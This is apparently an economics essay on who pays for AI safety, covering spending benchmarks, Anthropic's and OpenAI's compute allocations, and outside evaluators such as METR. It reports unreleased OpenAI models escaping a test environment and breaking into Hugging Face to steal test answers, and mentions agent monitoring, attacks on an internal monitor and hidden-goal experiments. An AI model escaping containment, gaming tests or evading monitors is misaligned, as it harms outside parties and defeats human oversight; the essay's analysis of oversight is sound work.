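The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, but cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The formula seems to count ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. If all ten years of cost are counted, the optimal spending under the same formula is zero at a 1 percent risk and about 8 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers'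 median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The case for spending far more than today therefore still holds at the risk levels many researchers believe in, but at a 1 percent risk it is weaker than Jones suggests.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead estimates how much society should be willing to give up to eliminate existential risk completely. It finds that the amount is at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even on the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic. But nothing on offer would eliminate the risk, and the estimate doesn't tell us what the first $10 billion would achieve.

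*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) measures the benchmark in computing power instead of money. It models a single developer that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, with the same 18-month takeoff and 75 percent risk as the race model. In the model, a regulator can move computing power into safety research as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

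If customers gave up enough to raise the safety share to a constant 14.8 percent, the risk would fall to 58 percent. Spending the same budget early would lower it to 51 percent. The developer would start with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and return to 5 percent halfway to the final level of capability. This works better because early research protects against all the later dangers, and customers lose less while the models are still fairly weak. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

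The computing power could also come from capability research, which would slow progress. Gan finds that, under the baseline assumptions, capability research becomes the cheaper source once it takes more than 64 percent of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and internal use as well as research.

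Gan partly assumes how much any of this reduces the risk. The paper sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, a target based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. It also leaves out competition. In Gan's race model, if every developer has to give safety research a larger share of its computing power, they all race faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

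### Executives have lives to lose too

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the people who run AI companies, their families and their shareholders. Askell and colleagues accept that harm on this scale falls partly on the company and its customers, but they think companies could still give it too little weight.

Executives and large shareholders have a personal stake in reducing the risk of death, but it is tiny compared with everyone else's. Suppose 100 of them each value their own life at $100 million, ten times the official figure of $10 million. Halving a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $500,000 to each of them, or $50 million in total. For 340 million Americans, valued at the official figure, it is worth $17 trillion.

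That comparison is a little unfair, because executives mostly spend other people's money. In the $1 trillion example, the original measure cost the company $1 billion more than it saved, but an executive who owns 0.1 percent of the shares would bear only $1 million of that. If the accident would kill everyone, such an executive should accept the loss if they value their own life at more than $200 million, and a rich founder with children might well do so.

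But a careful founder can still die in an accident caused by a rival. Jones told Gilson that each lab can reason that slowing down won't prevent whatever is going to happen, and that it may be safer than the others if it stays in the race. In Gan's race model, developers race even though they also lose everything in a catastrophe.

Disagreement about the probability of an accident may matter more than incentives. In the $1 trillion example, someone who cared equally about every victim would buy the $2 billion measure if the chance of an accident were above 0.4 percent. A company that counted only its own losses would buy it above 2 percent. That threshold is five times higher, but published estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more. A founder who cared about everyone but believed the chance was 0.1 percent would turn the measure down, while one who cared only about the company's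 losses but believed it was 5 percent would buy it.

Better evidence about the danger could therefore raise company spending without any new law, but only if it persuades the developers who think the risk is low. They are probably the most willing to start an AI company and release models early, so they may determine how fast the industry moves. Agreeing on the probability of a disaster also wouldn't close the gap between private and public stakes, which is much wider than a factor of five when the disaster could kill everyone.

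### The payer is also the source of the risk

Drug companies don't cause sleeping sickness, so a donor who pays for a new drug isn't taking over their responsibility. But an AI developer creates much of the risk that its safety team is trying to reduce, which makes the developer the obvious party to pay for that work. A donor who funds it may be paying for something the developer should have paid for itself.

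It also means a donor can't buy some of the most important safety measures. A foundation can fund a drug trial for sleeping sickness, but it can't delay an AI company's release or move the company's computing power into safety research. Donors would also struggle to cover the amounts involved. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Raising the safety share of that from 5 to 14.8 percent would cost about $540 million a quarter, more than 50 times the whole budget of the AI Safety Fund.

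Growth also has different effects in the two industries. A drug company that sells more malaria pills has more money for research, and there is less malaria. An AI developer that sells more also has more money for safety research, but it can use the same money to build a more dangerous model sooner.

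## What AI companies spend on safety and what changes it

Gan's models use an assumed figure for how much computing power a developer gives to safety research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety research took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20. No other leading developer seems to have published anything as direct, but Anthropic's figure is easy to misread.

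### Anthropic's 6 percent

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research is now done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. The 6 percent is a share of research and development only, so it excludes the computing power used to serve customers.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says Anthropic's estimate also excludes research that makes models both safer and more capable, and the computing power for safety classifiers, programs that screen a model's use for signs of danger. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative.

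These omissions make the number more useful for judging who will pay. If the commercial case is right, companies will fund joint products, but Anthropic excluded the clearest of these from the total. Most of the remaining work should have benefits that are harder to sell, and Anthropic was paying for some of it.

Computing power can understate the effort a company puts into safety, though. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model does. An alignment theorist may need little more than a laptop. A company could assign a third of its researchers to safety and still report that safety uses 6 percent of its computing power.

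Gan puts Anthropic's computing bill at $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which lets us turn the share into a rough dollar figure. If research took all of the roughly 73 percent that didn't go to serving paying customers, safety's 6 percent would be about $240 million a quarter. If research took only half of the total bill, it would be about $170 million. Some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give roughly $180 million a year. But these safety estimates are only 3 or 4 percent of Anthropic's computing bill, slightly below the 5 percent Gan assumed.

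Data from one week at one company can't show a trend, and safety's share of research chips can change without any change in safety work. If safety research uses six of every 100 research chips and the company pauses half of its other research, safety's share rises from 6 to 11 percent.

News reports also disagree about what a second number in Anthropic's post measures. According to IT之家, safety's share was about 12 percent when counting only research done by AI systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12 percent as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work, which would not measure safety spending.

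Anthropic had a political reason to publish its figures. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that they came out days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic wants other developers to report the same measures, and it chose computing power as a measure partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research. If Anthropic had only wanted to look good, it probably would have counted the dual-purpose research and announced a bigger number.

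Company accounts are little help in comparing safety spending. US accounting rules require listed companies to report their research and development spending, but not how much of it was for safety. Google DeepMind's costs are part of Alphabet's much larger accounts. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026, so investors can now see its total costs, but they can't tell from the total how much went to safety.

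### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI once promised a much larger share. In July 2023 it announced a team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

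The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company had 100 chips then and gave 20 of them to the team, the team's share would fall to 4 percent once the company had 500.

The story shows how safety research competes with other work inside a company when chips are scarce. A chip that runs a safety experiment can't serve a customer or train the next product, and the teams that bring in money can make a strong case for having it. OpenAI had published no timetable for handing over the computing power and had no outside auditor to check whether it did. The story doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on safety in total, because other people there also worked on it.

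### What the research is about

Companies' papers are a better guide than their financial accounts to what kinds of safety work they pay for. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability and sort them into eight categories. For much of the analysis, they split the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

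Before that adjustment, 383 of the companies' 2,540 papers, or 15 percent, were about safety or reliability, compared with 795 of the universities' 6,899, or just under 12 percent. By this measure the companies were, if anything, slightly more interested in safety than academics were. Researchers also cited the safety papers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than those of any university in the sample.

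The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to what happens when people use the products. Research on bias, for example, had come to be done almost entirely by academics. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for a list of high-stakes subjects, including medical and financial uses, persuasion, misinformation, made-up answers and coding errors. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with any of them.

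Strauss and colleagues mainly blame commercial incentives. A company that studies how its chatbot misleads patients may scare off customers or give evidence to someone suing it. But the universities had no chatbot to sell, and their figure was only 6 percent. Strauss and colleagues also note that outsiders can't see the records of how people use these systems, which hinders academics much more than companies. Both explanations are plausible, and a count of papers can't separate their effects.

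The list of neglected subjects also fits poorly with the commercial case, because it includes made-up answers and coding errors, which customers notice and would pay to avoid. Companies probably do work hard on reducing both, but publish little of that work because rivals would benefit. If so, a count of papers misses much of the safety work that sells best, as does Anthropic's 6 percent figure.

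Strauss and colleagues reused some data from Delaney and Guest's 2024 survey of the topics that companies had little reason to study. One of those topics, "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave), now looks less neglected. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an experiment in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. Such exercises are useful to a developer that worries about hidden goals in its own models.

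The developers' own use of AI agents has also grown enormously since 2024. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and its monitoring system had blocked about one action in every 47,000. A second system checks finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends roughly the 50 most worrying to human reviewers. A company that relies on agents this heavily is in effect a customer for its own safety work, because a misbehaving agent could damage the company's code or leak its secrets. It didn't have this reason to pay for oversight when it only sold chatbots. It still has little reason to care what its agents do to other companies' systems unless those companies find out.

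### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

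This was an unusually pure negative externality. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and the models weren't on sale, so no customer could have penalized OpenAI beforehand by choosing a safer product.

OpenAI already had a monitoring tool that might have caught the models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't used it on this test because it had underestimated what the models could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Before the incident, OpenAI mostly monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as large training runs and the agents its staff used.

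On August 18 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what the company had changed:

- It had stopped research work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and was letting each project resume only after a safety check or under new controls.
- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
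- It was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it didn't publish a total. According to 杨, the company also moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring.

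The only number OpenAI gave is that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This is unrelated to the 20 percent it promised in 2023. If those models account for a tenth of OpenAI's computing, monitoring uses about 2 percent of the total. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. For training and testing, there is no customer to bill.

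### Would OpenAI have acted without the break-in?

Part of the slowdown had another cause. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. It slowed work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Most of that framework dates from December 2023, so OpenAI was following a rule it had written long before, and it acted before Astra had hurt anyone. The delay was temporary, and OpenAI has since released Astra models.

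This is the best evidence that a developer can act on a warning. It is weakened by its timing, because the announcement came less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted to the most embarrassing accident in its history. Nobody can say whether the company would have applied its rule as strictly without the accident.

The monitoring is better evidence for the opposite view. OpenAI had the tool before July and could have used it more widely, but did so only after the accident. By then the company had changed its estimate of the danger, though the cost of monitoring the models hadn't changed much.

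Suppose monitoring a test costs $200,000, and an escape would cost the company $1 billion. If managers think the chance of an escape is one in 10,000, monitoring is worth at most $100,000 to them, and they skip it. After an escape has happened, they may put the chance at one in 1,000. Monitoring is then worth up to $1 million to them, and they buy it. The company considers only its own losses in both cases, but the monitoring it buys in the second also protects others.

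Little, if any, of the pressure appears to have come from customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that AI could become too capable for people to control. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike this kind of surprise.

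Hugging Face, the victim, also applied some pressure. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that others could study. This is close to the bargaining that Coase described, except that it began after the damage. It was possible because there was one obvious culprit and one obvious victim, whose chief executive could get a meeting, whereas people who catch an engineered virus will not be in that position.

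Competitors also didn't all learn the same lesson. Constantin reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. It may already have had better safeguards, or it may have welcomed the chance to catch up or pull ahead. OpenAI paused for two weeks while a close rival kept going, which simple race models predict a profit-seeking company would not do.

OpenAI's response was faster and more expensive than pessimistic models predict, but it mostly followed visible harm, like the response to the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL. Reacting afterwards is tolerable when the first accident is a break-in that the victim can repair, but the main reason to worry about underfunding is accidents that can't be repaired.

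### Amodei's list and Calvin's list

A company can also turn down money for the sake of safety without an accident prompting it. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of things Anthropic had done that fit poorly with its reputation for caution. Amodei replied with a list of his own, which he said far outweighed Calvin's. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises both lists.

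Amodei's list covers roughly the previous year. It includes these items:

- supporting SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was politically unpopular
- putting strict biological safeguards on its models
- delaying a model called Mythos
- accepting a clash with the Department of War over how it could use Claude
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- planning to give 5 percent of its shares to a fund for public causes

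The biological safeguards are the most persuasive evidence that a company takes harm to outsiders seriously. Strict filters annoy legitimate biologists, who may take their business elsewhere, while most of the people the filters protect will never be customers. Amodei said Anthropic adopted the safeguards after seeing worrying results in trials, and that it had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons.

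Other items are smaller sacrifices than they look. A safety law binds competitors too, so a company that wants to be careful loses less by supporting the law than by being careful alone. Amodei also listed Anthropic's support for export controls. That support lost the company some goodwill, but the controls hold back its Chinese rivals. The share gift is still only a plan. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices, but thinks other legitimate considerations left it little choice in several cases.

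Neither list prices every item, so neither can be totalled. Calvin's includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they came before his call for a slowdown. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is among the leaders. A reader who accepts that argument can count a new data centre as a contribution to safety. Otherwise, the sacrifices look small next to the spending on the AI race.

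### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

The most serious item on Calvin's list is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need for increasingly dangerous models and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. TBPN Digest's short news summary, *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), attributes the decision to competitive pressure and the lack of progress on federal regulation. The new policy allows Anthropic to release a model that it judged dangerous in its own reviews if competitors have already deployed similar ones. Calvin describes the change as abandoning unilateral promises to slow down or stop. Amodei defended it in October as necessary for flexibility.

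Anthropic's reasoning is somewhat persuasive for deliberate misuse but much weaker for accidents like the one at Hugging Face. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, keeping an equally capable one off the market prevents few attacks and may send customers to a less careful company. But a second model that can escape from its developer adds to the risk of an escape, whatever rivals have released.

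A company policy of releasing whatever another developer has already released is also a bad rule for everyone to follow, because it creates a weakest-link problem in which the least careful developer decides what the whole industry does.

Calvin also complains that a second document, Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

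The withdrawn promise matters because it was meant to take effect before anyone got hurt. OpenAI's similar rule slowed Astra in August 2026, so such rules have some value. But OpenAI is now rewriting its framework too. It says the new version will be broader, and it may well be stricter. In both cases the company that has to obey the rule can also change it, and it will be most tempted to do so when obeying would hurt it most.

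### Level, direction and type

On these figures, Anthropic's narrow safety research uses between $700 million and $1 billion of computing power a year. Including salaries, safety classifiers and dual-purpose research would raise the total, perhaps by a lot. Even several companies spending at that rate would fall far short of Jones's benchmark of at least 1 percent of GDP, about $290 billion a year for the United States. Better accounting wouldn't close a gap that large, though the estimate of the gap is only as reliable as the benchmark.

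The leading companies' spending on safety has almost certainly grown since 2023, because their computing power has grown so much, but it is unknown whether safety's share of their total spending has grown. At OpenAI, that share probably rose in August 2026, but some of the increase would have come from pausing other work, and the increase may not have lasted.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers. Safety's share of research is about 6 percent if we treat the other research as safety work, and 11 percent if we also count the classifiers as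 safety research. A change of definition could therefore nearly double the reported share.

Companies would also have a reason to relabel their work as safety if a high safety share won them praise or kept regulators away. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities research. That suits their purpose of slowing AI progress by limiting such research, but it would be misleading as a measure of what companies will pay for, because the doubtful cases include the joint products that companies have most reason to fund. A donor would want to see the safety total with the doubtful cases, which would show how much safety work the market supports, and the total without them, which would show how much companies do when it doesn't help them sell anything.

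## Why outside testing is hard to sell

An independent auditor could confirm how much computing power a company gives to safety, as Larsen and Dean propose, without learning whether its models are safe. Customers can't judge safety from experience, because they almost never see a rare failure. The developer's assurances don't settle the question, since a careless company can publish much the same assurances as a careful one.

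### Careful and careless developers look alike

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market, using the example of used cars with hidden defects, or "lemons."

Suppose half of all AI developers are careful and spend $300 per business customer on extra testing. A customer would pay $500 more for a model if it knew the developer had tested it properly. But it can't tell which models those are, so it will pay only $250 more for any model. The careful developers lose $50 on every customer, while the careless ones gain $250. The careful developers therefore stop testing, even though it is worth $200 more per customer than it costs, and customers then stop paying extra.

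Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can help such markets work. A company's guarantee against catastrophe is worth little if a catastrophe would bankrupt the company. A certificate from an outside evaluator is more promising. If it cost $100 per customer, a careful developer would collect $500, spend $400 and still gain, while a careless one would fail the test.

This could work for faults that hurt the customer. When a disaster would mostly hurt other people, the customer won't pay the extra $500, so nothing covers the evaluator's fee. Customers also have to trust the certificate, and an evaluator's work is about as hard to judge as a developer's.

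One of Anthropic's own reports shows why outsiders need to check AI companies' safety claims. In February 2026 the company argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in May (METR 2026). It agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but it found the evidence in the original report inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. For example, Anthropic had summarised a staff survey in a way that counted a missing answer as a "no". Few members of the public could have spotted such faults.

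### Why many evaluators are nonprofits

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits tend to arise where the people paying can't check what they get. Someone who pays to send food to a famine abroad never sees whether it arrives. A firm with shareholders could deliver half the food and keep the rest of the money. A nonprofit can pay salaries, but it can't distribute profits to owners, so the people who run it gain less from cheating.

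The public is in a similar position with AI testing. An evaluator could run the easy tests, skip two months of hard ones and write a report that looks just as thorough. If the evaluator had shareholders, they would keep the savings. METR, Transluce and Redwood Research are all nonprofits. But evaluators fit this pattern only loosely, because Apollo Research is now a for-profit company, and Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture.

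Hansmann's theory addresses only one reason to write a lenient report. A nonprofit that depends on developers' fees can still lose its biggest customer over a harsh one. Its staff may have friends at the company they are testing or hope to work there, and they usually need that company's permission to test anything.

### Four ways to pay an evaluator

| Who pays | Independence | Access | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
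| The developer under test | Weak, if it can choose a more lenient evaluator next time | Easy to arrange, but on the developer's terms | Potentially large |
| A pool of developers | Better, if the pool assigns the evaluators, though members could agree on soft tests | The pool can make access a condition of membership | Large if all the leading developers join |
| Government | Free of the developers' money, but open to political pressure | Strong if the law compels it, otherwise by consent | Depends on budgets and on hiring scarce experts |
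| Donors | No fees to lose, but donors can have interests of their own | Only by the developer's consent | Limited by what donors give |

Credit-rating agencies are the standard example of the risk in letting developers pay for their own testing. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until about 1970 investors bought the ratings, but the agencies then began charging borrowers instead, partly because photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. By the 2000s a bank selling a bundle of mortgages could take it to whichever agency offered the best grade. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

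Companies pay their own financial auditors too, and that arrangement has worked better, though it took a scandal to fix some of its faults. In 2000 the auditor Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, about half of it for work other than auditing. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect their work. Investors can also sue auditors, and listed companies are required to have one. AI evaluators have almost none of this support.

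An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested something closer to a pool. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a sample of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report an illegal level as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the pool alone achieved. Checking a judgement about whether a model is deceptive is also much harder than measuring a chimney's smoke a second time.

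A pool could easily raise enough money. A 0.1 percent levy on computing bills would bring in about $22 million a year from Anthropic alone, at its spending rate in the second quarter of 2026.

METR depends on donors instead. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. Its income has since grown, and as of August 2026 its *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million over six months. That is a lot for a small nonprofit but only slightly more than Anthropic spent on computing power in an average day that spring. Donations let METR refuse developers' fees, but they can't give its staff access to the developers.

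### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the break-in involved unreleased models, which supports its argument.

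In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove confidential information from them. METR can disclose any removal and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

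On October 20 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

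In November METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The work involved about 15 interviews and a review of internal data, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

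Anthropic had been less forthcoming. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe in July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

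The public probably wouldn't have learned any of this without an outside evaluator who had inside access. But it learned little about the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

That is a reasonable motive for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. A committee of British MPs asked about the redactions in late November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on December 4 that it could not give the committee the redacted material, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The public now has to trust METR instead of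 Anthropic, which is an improvement but still requires taking somebody's word.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't throw out its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which Gyges thinks would disqualify many of them as financial auditors. METR's free use of Anthropic's models is also worth real money, although METR could hardly study a company's models without using them.

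The points about size and legal power seem like valid objections to the bank comparison, but "no" is too strong. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's account of its own warning threshold shortly before the company's record share sale. A captured evaluator would have chosen a more convenient time or said nothing.

### OpenAI's visitors and its own staff

OpenAI also brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, after the Hugging Face break-in. METR investigated how the AI agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Donors were therefore supporting the investigation of an accident caused by one of the world's richest start-ups. In October METR described a follow-up in which one person from each group spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's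 internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

In September, Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability start-up Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, liked the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short.

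Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually clear about those terms:

- Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. They can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides.
- OpenAI pays for computing power and provides workspace, but pays Transluce nothing.
- OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends.
- OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
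- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying, because such models broke into Hugging Face. The board committee, which is outside management, will see those results, but customers and possible victims won't.

Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine their own safety training or the company's controls. Apollo can also tell the public about the limits on its work.

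Goodfire is an odder choice, because OpenAI had recently explored buying it and Anthropic already owns part of it. A company that might be bought has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer, even if nobody pays it for the assessment. OpenAI's rules do cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

A company's own safety staff know far more than any outside tester, but they can lose their jobs. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Outsiders can't tell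 which account is right, but either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Donations can replace the fees developers pay evaluators, but some of the donors have a stake in the developers. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. They were also early investors in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article that values their original stake at billions of dollars.

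Suppose a donor's stake is worth $5 billion. A critical report that knocked 1 percent off the share price would cost the donor $50 million, more than Redwood's whole grant. Even if the donor made no threats, an evaluator that knows where its money comes from might choose a less awkward project.

Gyges finds other links. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but admits there is no proof.

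The conflict could grow as more of the field's money comes from AI fortunes. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values that pledge at $112 billion. The forum essay *ea as a moloch nobody chose* argues that donors who share friends, advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic will tend to fund similar things, even if nobody plans it and a few of them support the company's critics.

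Moskovitz and Tuna have a good reply to concerns about personal gain. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from selling it. Moskovitz has also said that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing", which investors trying to raise a share price don't usually say. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

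To avoid the most direct conflict of interest, METR doesn't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule would exclude Anthropic's co-founders while they work there. As worded, it doesn't exclude an outside investor or a foundation funded by one.

The essay on shared interests also concedes that governments and older foundations such as MacArthur and Hewlett have begun to pay for AI safety work. An evaluator with several unrelated funders can risk upsetting one of them, whereas a developer that pays for its own test can punish a bad result directly. So donor money still seems to me less likely to compromise an evaluator than developer money, even when the donor owns shares.

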